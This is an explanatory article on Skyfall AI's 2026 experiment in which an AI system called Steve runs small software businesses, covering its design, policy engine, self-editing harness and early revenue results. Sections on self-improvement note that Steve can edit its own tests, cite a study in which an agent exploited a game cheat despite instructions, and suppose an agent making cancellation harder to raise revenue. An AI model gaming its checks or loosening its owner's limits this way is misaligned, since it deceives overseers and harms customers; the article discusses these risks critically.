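# Skyfall AI's test of whether AI can run a small business

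## What Skyfall set out to test in July 2026

On 20 July 2026 Skyfall AI, a start-up with offices in San Francisco and Toronto, announced that it would buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let its own AI system run it. Skyfall aimed to double the business's revenue within six months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported on 9 November that the company had bought three businesses.

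The announcement was also Skyfall's public launch. In its press release, *Introducing Skyfall AI*, Skyfall called itself a "neolab", a recent word for a young AI company organised around research. It wanted to find out whether an AI system can run and expand a digital business from end to end with little human intervention, and to identify how it fails. Owners could offer their companies for sale through a form on Skyfall's website.

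PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) recounted that the Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft had already made a virtual executive, Tang Yu, its rotating CEO. The Polish drinks company Dictador had named a robot, Mika, its "experimental CEO", according to Futurism. Those were largely symbolic appointments at existing companies, whereas Skyfall proposed to buy a company for its test, let an AI make the daily decisions and judge the outcome by revenue.

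Skyfall is a for-profit company, and in the same release it said it would bring out software in the coming months to automate dozens of tasks for chief executives and entrepreneurs. Hemmadi (2026), in *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business*, described the purchase as a way for the firm to demonstrate its own technology. Skyfall therefore designed the test, runs it, reports on it, and gains if the results look good.

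### The terms

Skyfall wanted to buy a SaaS ("software as a service") business, a company that sells software over the internet, usually by monthly subscription. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reported that Skyfall was looking for "micro-B2B-SaaS" firms, meaning very small ones that sell to other businesses. Sam Pasupalak, Skyfall's chief executive, told BetaKit that the first would either be owner-operated or have one to five employees or contractors. Press reports that drew on Forbes, which broke the story, described a wider target. Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, for example, included e-commerce businesses. Skyfall mentioned only SaaS in its own release.

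A software firm suits the experiment because a program can access much of the business directly. Its prices, advertisements, customer emails, product code and accounts are all in computer systems, and it has no physical goods to handle.

Skyfall limited people to these jobs:

- signing the acquisition documents;
- setting up the initial AI systems;
- creating payment portals and bank accounts;
- filing tax and regulatory documents.

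The AI was to handle the rest, which PYMNTS, again following Forbes, listed as pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Pasupalak conceded to BetaKit that some human skills were beyond the technology, such as managing the relationships a business depends on.

How quickly the AI would take over is less clear. Gizmodo wrote that it would run "much of the company" and gradually reduce human involvement. One of Skyfall's investors wrote in NextView Ventures' *Beyond the Next Word* of "virtually no human hands on the wheel". Skyfall's phrase, "minimal human oversight", fits either account. The difference matters because if people were still making many of the decisions halfway through, the revenue figure would measure the combined performance of people and the AI. By November Skyfall AI was describing a human owner who sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions,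 which is a larger role than any on the July list.

The $1 million was the most Skyfall would pay for the business. It was not a prize or a budget for the AI to spend on running the company, though a headline about ex-Microsoft leaders betting the money, like the one on IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026), could give either impression. Skyfall would own the business after buying it, so its potential loss was any fall in the business's value plus the cost of running it.

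To double in six months, revenue must grow about 12% a month. A subscription business also has to make up for churn, the share of paying customers who cancel in a given period. A firm with 100 subscribers, a fixed price and churn of 5% a month would lose 5 subscribers in the first month and need 17 new ones to stay on course. In the sixth month, it would lose 9 and need 31. It could raise its prices instead, but that may drive more customers away.

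Skyfall set the goal in revenue rather than profit, so an AI that spent heavily on advertising could reach it while losing money. The natural baseline is revenue at the time of purchase, which is easy to measure. But comparing later revenue with that baseline cannot separate the AI's effect from what would have happened anyway. A firm that was already growing fast might have doubled its revenue under its old owner, and a neglected one might grow under any attentive owner.

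Skyfall promised regular updates and research once the experiment had begun, and PYMNTS reported that the company would document failures as well as successes. That record could be more useful than the final revenue figure, because the result from one business over six months cannot show how often the method works.

### The founders and the Microsoft label

Skyfall has three founders: Sam Pasupalak; Kaheer Suleman, the chief technology officer; and Sam's brother Sumit Pasupalak, the chief product officer. IBTimes UK called them former Microsoft AI executives. That description comes from Maluuba, a Canadian AI company that Sam Pasupalak and Suleman started in 2011 and sold to Microsoft in 2017. Sumit Pasupalak did not co-found Maluuba, but Hemmadi notes that he has also launched start-ups.

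Sam Pasupalak and Suleman met in an AI class at the University of Waterloo (Schwartz, 2017, *Microsoft Deepens AI Portfolio with Maluuba Buy*). Their company, Maluuba, worked on getting computers to understand ordinary language, at first for voice assistants. According to the University of Waterloo's *From Waterloo to Microsoft*, its software was on more than 50 million phones and televisions by 2015, the year it opened a research office in Montreal. There it worked on machine reading and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A few months after the sale to Microsoft, Stanciuc writes, a Maluuba team reached the maximum score of 999,990 in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man by splitting the game among more than 150 cooperating agents. Skyfall also divides a large job among specialised agents, but a company has no maximum score and can't restart after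 a mistake.

Microsoft (2017) announced the purchase on 13 January 2017 and completed it on 1 February. The two companies did not disclose the price at the time. Skyfall now puts it at $160 million, and Hemmadi gives the same figure.

Microsoft said that the team the two men had built would join its Artificial Intelligence and Research organisation, and gave neither founder a new title. An undated speaker's biography, Startupfest's *Sam Pasupalak*, lists him as still chief executive of Maluuba after the sale, in charge of its strategy, research plans and partnerships. Suleman was Maluuba's chief technology officer when Microsoft bought it. In January 2018 Microsoft (2018) brought in Geoff Gordon, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct its Montreal lab. By that summer the University of Waterloo was writing that the sale had let Pasupalak take time off to climb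 Kilimanjaro and study history. Skyfall makes a larger claim, that Maluuba "went on to become Microsoft AI in Canada", where the team helped to oversee early AI development. Calling the two men "ex-Microsoft" is fair enough, but their work founding and running an AI lab that Microsoft bought is better documented.

Skyfall's backers are Fidelity, Inovia Capital, Touring Capital, M13, NextView Ventures and Garage Capital. The company has not said how much they invested. Samir Kumar, a general partner at Touring Capital, said in the July release that his firm's relationship with the founders went back to the Maluuba days. Skyfall has a staff of 25. Pasupalak told Forbes, in remarks that Gizmodo quoted, that the company might look at automating businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, "perhaps next year".

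### Why Skyfall wanted a real business

Skyfall's case for the experiment starts with a criticism of large language models (LLMs). LLMs, such as Claude and GPT, are AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. They produce text by repeatedly making this prediction and adding to the text.

An LLM by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools and a goal, and it then takes a series of actions on its own, such as looking up a customer's account, issuing a refund and sending a confirmation email. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies its instructions, memory, tools and permissions, and divides the work if there are several agents. Skyfall describes Steve, the system it announced in November, as a harness.

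Skyfall argued in July that this was not enough to run a company. It wrote that today's models are good at generating text but are cut off from "the causal logic of business operations". Pasupalak argued that a chief executive makes hundreds of decisions a week, and that automating the job takes a system that can plan far ahead and understands how marketing spending affects sales or how staffing changes affect productivity. AI would therefore have to move from predicting the next word to "forecasting the next state of an organization".

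A world model predicts how a situation will change if someone takes a given action. BetaKit explained the term in the sense common in robotics, where systems learn from physical and spatial data and build something like an internal 3D picture of their surroundings. Skyfall's "Enterprise World Model" applies the idea to a company. It would start from the current state of the business, predict the state that would follow a possible decision, and continue from there, so that a planner could compare thousands of possible actions before taking one.

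The later steps matter because a decision that looks successful in its first month can reduce revenue later. Suppose a firm has 1,000 subscribers at $20 a month, loses 3% of them each month and, for simplicity, gains no new ones. Its monthly revenue falls from $20,000 to about $13,900 after a year. Now suppose it raises the price to $25, a tenth of the subscribers leave at once, and monthly churn among the rest rises to 6%. Monthly revenue jumps to $22,500 and stays above what it would have been at the old price for three months, but it falls below that level in the fourth and is about $10,700 after a year.

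The arithmetic in that example is easy, but it is hard to know in advance that a tenth of the customers will leave and that churn will double. A world model needs a source for such numbers. A very small firm has few customers and may never have changed its price, so its records may offer little to learn from. Skyfall's answer is a system that keeps learning as it operates. Morgan Blumberg, a partner at M13, said that Pasupalak had seen early on that LLMs "would not be continual learners", meaning that they would not keep improving from experience after training. Skyfall's first product, Morpheus, is a platform for research on that problem. It simulates a business, beginning with a warehouse, in which conditions change and the effects of past actions accumulate without being reset.

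Predicting words and predicting consequences are less distinct than Skyfall and its investors suggest. An LLM learns by predicting text, but that alone doesn't determine what it can do. A forecast of next month's cancellations can be written as text, and an LLM agent can also write and run a small simulation. Tests are needed to show whether such agents manage badly over long periods. Skyfall had some of its own, including a theme-park simulator in which people did much better than LLM agents. Gizmodo also described a Skyfall benchmark on which current models handled simple tasks well but struggled when decisions had long-term consequences.

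Simulations were not going to convince a buyer, though. Pasupalak told Forbes, "If you want a truly autonomous business, you have to buy a business". A real firm has customers who can leave and competitors who react, and nobody at Skyfall wrote the rules for how they behave. But buying a business could not test the argument about world models. If revenue doubled, the cause might be the world model, the LLM agents working alongside it, or a new owner with 25 staff and a strong interest in the outcome. Telling these apart would require a comparison, such as the same agents running a similar business without the world model, and the July terms did not include one.

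## How the system called Steve decides and acts

Skyfall launched Steve on 9 November 2026 and published its first outline of how the system works. The company calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO" and says it can run SaaS businesses and Shopify apps, add-ons for online shops on the Shopify platform. Stanciuc, who calls the system by its full name, Steve-001, describes it as a network of AI agents. Nearly all public information about the design comes from Skyfall.

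A decision passes through Steve in roughly this order:

1. Steve takes in the records of the business.
2. A code world model, which is a program that links customers, product use, revenue and costs, simulates possible actions and estimates their effects.
3. Steve makes a proposal, which can carry a forecast, a time frame and a confidence level.
4. The policy engine checks the chosen action against a set of rules.
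5. If the rules allow it, a specialist agent carries the action out.
6. Steve compares the result with the forecast, then revises the code world model and the plan.

The human owner sets the goals and permissions and approves the largest decisions.

### The code world model

Skyfall has not published Steve's code world model. A minimal one for a subscription business might need only two lines:

- subscribers next month = subscribers now × (1 − churn) + visitors × share who buy
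- revenue next month = subscribers next month × price

A planner can change an input, run the program forward 12 times and read the revenue after a year. This takes a fraction of a second, so the planner can try thousands of options. People can also read the program and find the assumption behind a forecast, which is much harder with a neural network.

However, the program accounts only for what someone has written into it. In the two lines above, the price affects neither churn nor the share of visitors who buy, so a planner using them would recommend raising the price without limit.

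Some of the information that a model of a business needs can be looked up. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) examines the software that large organisations use to track requests and approvals. In these systems, one change to a record can set off a chain of others, according to rules that each organisation writes. The researchers asked LLMs to predict the changes and scored how closely the predictions matched what happened, with 100 as a perfect match. GPT-5 scored about 42 when given the rules and about 10 without them. Models the researchers trained on past records did well on familiar systems but got worse when the rules changed. Skyfall had worked on the same kind of prediction in its benchmark *World of Workflows* (2026). According to Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues, leading models tested on that benchmark struggled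 to follow effects over several steps.

Steve can look up a billing rule in the same way, but it still has to estimate how customers will behave, because no rulebook covers that.

### Other systems called world models

In much press coverage, "world model" means something quite different. World Labs' *RTFM* describes a model that learned from large amounts of video to generate video as a user moves through a scene. *Beyond Pixel Context Windows* (Garcin, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also simulates a 3D scene to keep the video consistent. Fortune (2026) reported on Overworld, a start-up whose video-game scenes change as a character walks through them.

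This sense of the term, which BetaKit applied to Skyfall, doesn't fit Steve's code world model. Skyfall builds that model from business records, and it is more like a spreadsheet that projects next year's sales. *Business World Model* (2026) draws the same distinction. It proposes a type of model made up of business entities, possible actions and uncertain human responses, because existing world models mostly represent physical or visual environments.

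Skyfall's product names add to the confusion. On 19 October 2026, three weeks before Steve-001, Skyfall AI announced SKY-001, which really is a visual and spatial model. It turns a text description or sketch into a sequence of steps for drawing a physical product, such as a drone, in computer-aided design software. Skyfall has not described any role for SKY-001 in running the businesses.

### Choosing between two advertising campaigns

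Skyfall illustrates planning with a choice between two advertising campaigns. A cheap one may bring many visitors but few buyers, and Steve could compare it with one aimed at people likely to pay. Skyfall gave no figures, so the numbers in this table are invented. In this example, a subscription costs $20 a month, every buyer stays for at least three months, and advertising is the only cost.

| Campaign | Spend | Visitors | Share who buy | Buyers | Revenue per buyer in three months | Revenue minus spend |
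|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | $60 | $200 |
| Targeted, as the model assumes | $1,000 | 400 | 8% | 32 | $60 | $920 |
| Targeted, if only 4% buy | $1,000 | 400 | 4% | 16 | $60 | −$40 |

On the model's assumptions, Steve would choose the targeted campaign. Steve's proposal might forecast 32 new subscribers and $1,920 in revenue within three months, with 80% confidence that the campaign will pay for itself. The time frame matters because after one month those 32 subscribers would have paid only $640, so a campaign going to plan would look like a failure.

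Suppose the 8% came from past visitors who had been referred by a friend. Strangers who click on an advertisement might be half as likely to buy. The targeted campaign would then lose $40, and the cheap one would have been the better choice. The targeted campaign is better only if more than 5% of its visitors buy. A bad enough model can be worse than none. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner that relied on an LLM's guesses about what would happen next scored 0, while a simple rule with no model scored 5. Some of the LLM's answers may have failed only because the planner could not read them.

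Steve could detect this mistake, because it had forecast 32 buyers and got 16. It could then lower the assumed share to 4% and try the cheap campaign next. The opposite mistake is harder to catch. If the model assumed 4% when the truth was 8%, Steve would run the cheap campaign, get the 20 buyers it had forecast and have no sign that the assumption was wrong. Comparing forecasts with results tests only the assumptions behind the actions Steve takes, so Steve also needs to try some options that look second best.

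One way to do that is a small trial. Spending $250 on the targeted campaign would bring 100 visitors, and about 8 of them would buy if the 8% figure was right. Even then, there is about a 9% chance that 4 or fewer would buy, which would make the campaign look bad. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well LLMs handle this kind of problem. In its simulations, a model can pay for management reports or a short, noisy pilot of a change before it submits a final plan.

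A missed forecast also doesn't show what went wrong. If 16 people buy instead of 32, the advertisement may have reached the wrong people, the payment page may have been broken, or a competitor may have been holding a sale. Skyfall says that each change Steve makes to itself links a problem or missed forecast to the component that produced it, but hasn't explained how Steve identifies that component.

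Steve may also be slow to give up an assumption that used to be true. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that learns the rules of a business-software system by editing records and watching what else changes. It records its findings as readable rules and carries them forward. The researchers then altered one existing rule, added a new one and switched off a third, without telling the agent. With each of the three LLMs they tried, the agent corrected the altered rule and found the new one, but it never dropped the rule that no longer applied. That would have required noticing that something had stopped happening. A small business might face the same problem with a discount that has stopped winning customers. Random variation in sales would make that change harder to notice than one in software whose rules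 always have the same effect.

Checking the forecasts against outcomes could show how good the world model is, which the revenue figures cannot. If Steve gives 50 proposals a confidence of 80%, about 40 of the forecasts should come true. Skyfall published no comparison of forecasts with outcomes at launch. It promised public dashboards showing each business's goals, metrics, decisions and changes to the harness, but did not list forecasts among their contents.

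### What Steve may do without asking

Before an action runs, the policy engine compares a structured description of it with an ordered list of rules. It checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers, and it returns one of four results:

- run the action automatically;
- run it and notify someone;
- ask for approval;
- block it.

In Skyfall's example, an owner lets Steve issue refunds of up to $30 automatically and requires approval for anything larger. If a customer asks for $45 back, the engine holds the refund until the owner decides, while Steve carries on with other work. The rule that applied stays attached to the decision, so the owner can later see why Steve did or did not act.

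The order of the rules could matter a lot. An owner might have one rule that allows refunds of up to $30 and another that requires approval for anything involving a customer who has threatened to sue. A $20 refund to such a customer matches both. Many systems of this kind apply the first matching rule, so the owner would have to put the lawsuit rule higher on the list for the refund to require approval. Skyfall has not said how Steve resolves such cases.

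A limit on single actions doesn't limit their total. Forty refunds of $30 come to $1,200, and the rule in Skyfall's example would allow all of them. The owner would need a second rule that caps refunds per day or per customer, and the engine would have to keep count. The check also depends on an accurate description of the action. If an agent recorded a $45 refund as account credit, a rule about refunds might not apply to it.

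Even when it works perfectly, the policy engine checks only whether an action is allowed, not whether the action is a good one. With a spending limit of $1,500, it would approve the targeted campaign in the table whether 8% or 4% of visitors were going to buy.

Skyfall also says the engine uses "rules that were learnt over time" alongside those the owner sets. If an owner approved 20 refunds of $40 in a row, for example, Steve might learn a rule that refunds of that size no longer need approval. That would save the owner time but raise the limit without the owner deciding to. Skyfall says improvements to the harness must stay within the owner's limits, which suggests that a learned rule cannot loosen one. It has not said whether the owner must confirm learned rules before they take effect.

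### How Steve changes itself

Skyfall says that Steve improves through "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that usually refers to something more ambitious in AI research. For example, The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* covers a company that plans to build AI that improves AI and regards this as the quickest route to superintelligence.

Steve modifies itself mainly by editing its harness. According to Skyfall, it can edit its own code, its skills (stored instructions for particular tasks), the setup of its agents, its tests and its code world model. Skyfall does not mention Steve changing the underlying LLM. The process is recursive because Steve runs its next tasks on the edited harness, and the results can lead it to change the planning and testing methods it used to make the earlier edits.

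One of the two examples Skyfall gave concerns lifecycle emails, which a business sends at set points in a customer's time with a product, such as after sign-up or before a free trial ends. Steve tried different approaches, compared the results and rewrote its instructions to follow the versions that did best.

Marketers have run such tests for decades, but a very small firm has few customers, which makes the results less reliable. Suppose Steve sends each of two emails to 200 people, and 6 upgrade after the first and 10 after the second. Two equally good emails would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. If Steve rewrites its instructions after every such result, many of the changes will be responses to random differences. Skyfall did not report how many people received the emails or how Steve measured success.

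The other example is a deadlock between two agents during a routine website update. A growth agent assigned the deployment, the step that puts the new version online, to an engineering agent. According to Stanciuc, the engineering agent sent it straight back, and the two kept passing it back and forth. Neither took responsibility, and one lacked the access needed to deploy. Steve eventually changed its harness so that a coordinating agent steps in when others disagree and decides who does what.

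A human manager would probably have made the same change. The change covers all disputes of this kind, not just the one update, so it is a better example of self-revision than the emails. It would not help if no agent had the necessary access, because the coordinator would have nobody to assign. Skyfall has not said how long the loop lasted, or whether Steve or a person noticed it first.

Because Steve can also edit its tests, a change that makes a test easier to pass may look like an improvement. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a method with more safeguards for agents that work under company policies. The method also rewrites an agent's skills in a loop, but each new version has to pass a check that includes a sample of earlier cases, so a fix is less likely to bring back an old problem. Skyfall says it records each change and its effect in later runs, and that the policy engine governs the changes,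 but it has not described any tests that Steve cannot alter.

*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that found a way to obtain resources without producing them in Factorio, a game about building factories. The agent used this shortcut despite a recurring instruction not to cheat, then saved it as a skill for later use. The paper recommends giving such agents as little access as possible, checking their results independently and keeping the ability to undo bad changes. An agent with a revenue target might take a comparable shortcut by making it harder for customers to cancel. Revenue would rise at first and the forecast might prove accurate, so probably only a rule or a person would stop the agent.

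### The undisclosed LLM

At launch, Skyfall did not name the LLMs behind Steve's agents. The agents write emails and change website code, so they almost certainly use at least one LLM, but Skyfall has not said whether it built its own or pays for another company's.

That makes it even harder to separate the effect of the world model from that of the LLM agents. If Skyfall switched to a newer LLM during the test, Steve could improve without learning anything from experience. To rule that out, Skyfall would have to publish which LLM each business ran on and when that LLM changed.

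## What happened at the first three businesses

Skyfall published its first results on 9 November 2026, the day it launched Steve. One of its three businesses had more than doubled its monthly revenue, one was slightly below its level at purchase, and one had just started. Skyfall keeps the businesses anonymous and refers to them by number.

| Business | Time on Steve | Monthly revenue | What else Skyfall reported |
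|---|---|---|---|
| One | Over two months | Up 127.7% | The growth came "over the last quarter" |
| Two | Over two months | 3% below its level at purchase | Revenue had fallen for five years and is now stable; new customers are arriving |
| Three | One week | Not reported | Too early to judge |

The two percentages come from Stanciuc, who received the results from Skyfall AI before the launch. In its release, the company rounded the first to 2.3 times and wrote that revenue at the second business had "stabilized", without mentioning the 3% shortfall.

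### Progress towards doubling revenue

Skyfall's July goal was to double revenue within six months of buying a business. Its November release gives no purchase dates, but the company was still buying its first business on 20 July and had two running on Steve by about 9 September. The six months for those two should therefore end between late January and early March 2027. The third business has until early May at the latest.

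Business one has already passed the target, provided its revenue holds up. But some of the growth may have come before Steve, because the growth was over a three-month quarter and Steve had been in place for a little over two months. If revenue grew at a steady rate, it rose by about 32% in the first month and by 73% over the other two. If Skyfall meant the calendar quarter from July to September, Steve was in place only for the last part of it.

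The size of the business matters too. A 127.7% rise could take monthly revenue from $30,000 to $68,310, or from $300 to $683. Ten new customers paying $38 a month would account for nearly all of the smaller increase.

Skyfall also reported "total monthly revenue", which may include one-off payments. Subscription companies often report monthly recurring revenue instead, which spreads an annual payment over 12 months. If a business with $2,000 a month in subscriptions sells 13 annual plans at $200 each, its total revenue that month rises 130% to $4,600, but its recurring revenue rises by only $217, or 11%.

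Business two is much further from its target. It is 3% below its starting level and has to grow by 106% in less than four months, or at least 20% a month. The original target required about 12% a month.

The 3% figure doesn't show that Steve has stopped the five-year decline, though doing so would still be an achievement. A business that shrinks by 17% a year loses about 3% in two months, so a continuing decline could produce the same result. Monthly figures would help, because a 3% drop followed by a flat month would suggest that the decline had stopped, while two drops of 1.5% would not. The new customers are more encouraging, because the business had earlier gone through a period without any, but Skyfall has not said how many there are.

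### Revenue growth without profit

The business in this table is invented. It sells subscriptions at $50 a month, and its new owner has handed it to an AI system and started advertising.

| | Month before the sale | Third month after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 40 | 92 |
| Revenue | $2,000 | $4,600 |
| Hosting and payment fees | $300 | $500 |
| Advertising | $0 | $3,000 |
| Computing for the AI | $0 | $900 |
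| Staff time (20 hours at $50) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit or loss | $700 profit | $800 loss |

Revenue has grown 2.3 times, the same multiple Skyfall reported for business one. But a monthly profit of $700 has become a loss of $800, and people are working as many hours as before.

The loss could be a good investment if the new subscribers stay. If the owner stopped advertising, nobody new signed up, other costs stayed the same and 5% of subscribers cancelled each month, the business would have about 68 subscribers after six months and make about $1,000 a month, more than before the sale. If 20% cancelled each month instead, it would have about 24 and lose $1,200 a month.

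The profit a business reports also depends on whose accounts include the costs. If the parent company paid for the computing and the staff, the business's own accounts for the third month would show a profit of $1,100. Skyfall has its own staff and computing bills, so a profit figure for one of its businesses would mean little unless it included a share of both.

To judge the three businesses, an outsider would need several figures that are missing from Skyfall's release:

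- revenue in dollars for each month, starting well before the purchase;
- the price and date of each purchase;
- spending on advertising and computing;
- profit after those costs;
- churn, which Skyfall called "high" at business two before Steve without giving a rate;
- the hours that Skyfall's staff spent on each business;
- the number of actions that people approved, rejected or reversed.

Skyfall should have most of these already. The policy engine records each decision, so counting the requests for approval should be easy. Staff hours are at least as important but harder to track, because an engineer who repairs the website directly may not be recorded there.

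PYMNTS suggested that if Skyfall's AI doubled revenue, investors who buy small companies could use AI to reduce the management costs that make such purchases expensive. That would work only if the AI cost less than the manager it replaced, and revenue figures alone are not enough to determine whether it does.

Some of the missing information could appear on the public dashboards that Skyfall promised. The company wrote on 9 November that it "plans to launch" them alongside the announcement, so they may not have been ready that day. Each dashboard is meant to cover one business under an anonymous name. The metrics might include monthly revenue and churn, but Skyfall did not mention costs or staff hours.

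There is good reason to keep the businesses anonymous, because customers who knew that an AI was handling refunds might try to trick it, and curious visitors could distort the sales figures. But anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking the dashboards against other sources, such as customer reviews or the previous owner's account. An independent accountant could verify the revenue and costs without revealing the businesses' names.

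### Other explanations for the growth

Even if business one turned out to be profitable, it would be hard to say how much of the growth came from Steve, because other things changed when Skyfall took over.

An owner who runs a tiny software business alone may never have had an advertising budget. If Skyfall supplied one, some of the new customers would probably have come no matter who was in charge.

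Another is the new owner's attention. Anyone connecting Steve to a company's records, payment system and code might notice that the sign-up page fails on some phones or that the price hasn't changed in six years, and could fix either problem without an AI.

The staff may have changed too. Pasupalak told BetaKit in July that any workers at the first business Skyfall bought would get a "generous departure package" and help finding a new job. According to Stanciuc, Skyfall has not said whether anyone worked at the businesses it bought. If people did leave, costs would have fallen, but the business would also have lost people who knew its customers. That could have made Steve's job harder, so the other changes may not all have helped it.

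Skyfall also chose the businesses. A buyer who wants to double revenue will look for companies with room to grow, and those might have grown under many new owners. Business two had gone through a period with no new paying users. Unusually bad periods tend to be partly bad luck, so some improvement is likely afterwards even if nobody does anything, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

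Luck could also explain the result at business one. If, for illustration, one in ten small software businesses doubled its revenue within six months of being sold, whoever bought it, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of two such businesses did so. One success among the first two would then be only weak evidence of Steve's ability.

### What a live business can test

Skyfall still had good reasons to use real businesses. As its investor NextView Ventures wrote, most AI companies prove themselves with a benchmark or a demo, whereas Skyfall would have to live with the consequences of failure. A real business can also reveal problems that nobody would think to build into a simulation.

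A simulation might never have revealed the deadlock between Steve's two agents over a website update, because whoever built it would normally give each agent the access it needs. At a real business, passwords and permissions are spread over many services, and access mistakes like this one are common.

One business is enough to discover a failure like that, or to show that something is possible. If Steve ran a company for six months and nobody stepped in, that would show that an AI system can do the job, however similar companies did over the same period. Proving it would take a complete record of what people did. Skyfall needs to compare Steve's results with other businesses when it claims that Steve makes "better decisions" or caused the growth.

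In July, Skyfall AI said the experiment should identify "critical failure scenarios". The November release describes one failure, the deadlock, which Steve had already fixed. Two businesses running for more than two months have probably produced others, such as advertisements that lost money or replies that annoyed customers. Descriptions of those failures would help anyone building a similar system, even without a comparison group.

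An opinion piece in UNLEASH (2026) gives the experiment a decent chance of working, but says success would only show that running a small SaaS business was "mostly administration all along". It argues that in a larger company, the difficulty shifts from making good decisions to making sure everyone understands them the same way.

That is a reasonable objection to Pasupalak's hope of moving on to businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, because running a company with no employees cannot show whether an AI can lead people. The objection is weaker for small businesses, because setting prices and choosing which customers to pursue are usually considered management. If those tasks are relabeled "administration" as soon as software can do them, no result could count as evidence that AI can manage.

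### The human owner's larger role

Under the July terms, people would do the paperwork and set up the first systems, and the AI would handle the rest. BetaKit wrote that the founders hoped to need "few, or maybe even no, humans" for a company's operational work. In November, Skyfall wrote that a human owner "still sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions".

Yet in the same release Skyfall says it is running the three businesses "autonomously". The two descriptions are compatible if "autonomously" refers only to daily operations, but in July Skyfall had promised more than that.

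The November description may partly reflect its audience, since Skyfall was introducing Steve as a product and a business owner thinking of using it would want the final say. But Stanciuc describes the same arrangement at the three businesses Skyfall bought. Skyfall owns them, so someone at Skyfall presumably makes the critical decisions. The company has not said who, or what they have decided.

Alternatively, November may have been a middle stage in the gradual handover that Gizmodo described in July. If so, the hours people spend on each business should fall each month, which is another reason to publish those hours.

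Keeping a person in charge of the largest decisions is sensible with a system this new, but it makes the revenue figure harder to interpret, because one large decision can matter more than thousands of small ones. For example, Steve might send 2,000 emails and answer 300 support requests in a month when the owner decides to end the free version of the product. If many free users start paying, that one decision could account for most of the month's growth, even though a simple count would show 2,300 actions by the AI and one by a person.

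To show how much credit Steve deserves, Skyfall would have to publish the important decisions and who first suggested each one. Steve would deserve much of the credit if it had proposed ending the free version, forecast the effect and asked for permission, but very little if the idea came from the owner and Steve only changed the website.

### The plan to buy five more start-ups

With the November results, Skyfall announced a $2 million programme to buy five early-stage start-ups and run them on Steve. That is an average of $400,000 per start-up. Founders can apply to have their products run "100% autonomously". The purchases would increase the number of businesses Skyfall owns from three to eight.

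More businesses would give Steve a wider range of problems to deal with, which is Skyfall's stated reason for the programme. They would also make at least one success more likely by chance. If one business in ten would double its revenue anyway, as in the earlier illustration, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight would do so. The best results would therefore mean little without the results from all the other businesses.

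Early-stage start-ups are also hard to measure by revenue growth. A company that earns $100 a month can double its revenue with a few new customers, the target is meaningless for one that earns nothing, and some young companies are already growing quickly. Skyfall set its July goal for a single business and did not repeat it in the November release, so it is unclear whether the goal applies to each of the eight businesses, to their combined revenue or only to the first.

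Skyfall could use the new purchases to compare Steve fairly with human managers. It would buy a group of similar businesses and draw lots to decide which ones Steve runs and which get a human manager, so that it couldn't give Steve the most promising companies, even unintentionally. Both groups would have the same budget and the same help from Skyfall's engineers. Skyfall would announce beforehand what it will measure and when, and afterward report the result for every business.

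Five businesses are too few to compare Steve with human managers. If Steve ran three and human managers ran two, Steve's three would take the top three places by luck one time in ten. With ten businesses split evenly, Steve's five would take the top five by luck one time in 252. But buying ten businesses at the programme's average price would cost $4 million, plus the managers' salaries.

In a cheaper design, Skyfall would buy all five start-ups at once, give each the same advertising budget and leave the founders in charge at first. It would then move the businesses to Steve one at a time, in random order. The businesses still run by their founders would show how much growth to expect from the new money and the new owner without the AI.

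The cheapest option would be to follow the businesses that Skyfall considered but didn't buy. They would be a less reliable comparison, because Skyfall had reasons for turning them down and they would not have received its money. But they would give a rough idea of how similar businesses did over the same months. Skyfall could still do this for its first three businesses by asking the owners it turned down how their revenue has changed since the summer.

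## What Skyfall's theme-park simulator showed

Before it bought any business, Skyfall tested LLM agents on an imaginary one in a game. The game let its researchers run the same agent on the same business with and without a world model and compare the results, which they couldn't do by buying a single business.

*Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) described the game and the first scores. All eight authors, including Pasupalak and Suleman, worked at Skyfall. They posted the paper in November 2025 and revised it on 10 July 2026, ten days before Skyfall's public launch.

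### How the game works

The player manages a theme park on a 20-by-20 grid with a path, water, an entrance and an exit. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or changing a shop's stock order. Guests then spend the day in the park. A game lasts 50 days on easy and 100 on medium.

Many of the decisions affect each other. More rides attract more guests, who drop more litter, and a dirty park gets a lower rating and so fewer guests. A food shop wastes money if it orders too much and runs out if it orders too little. Guests act on their hunger, thirst and remaining money but choose partly at random, so the same decisions can earn the park different amounts of money.

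Rides, shops and staff come in four levels of quality. On easy, the player can buy any of them from the start. On medium, the player has to unlock the better ones through research, and research into an expensive ride is wasted if the park can't afford to build it.

The score is the park's value on the last day, counting cash, the resale price of the rides and shops, and a small amount for research. This is a better measure of management than the revenue goal Skyfall later set for a real business, because wasting money lowers the score.

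### The scores and the human ceiling

The researchers tested six LLMs from 2025. Each played three games on each of three layouts and could consult the game's manual. The table shows average scores as a percentage of a human ceiling.

| LLM | Easy | Easy after practice | Medium | Medium after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.80 | 8.70 | 4.44 | 6.52 |
| Grok 4 | 2.82 | 1.37 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
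| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.28 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.82 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.36 | – | 0.27 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
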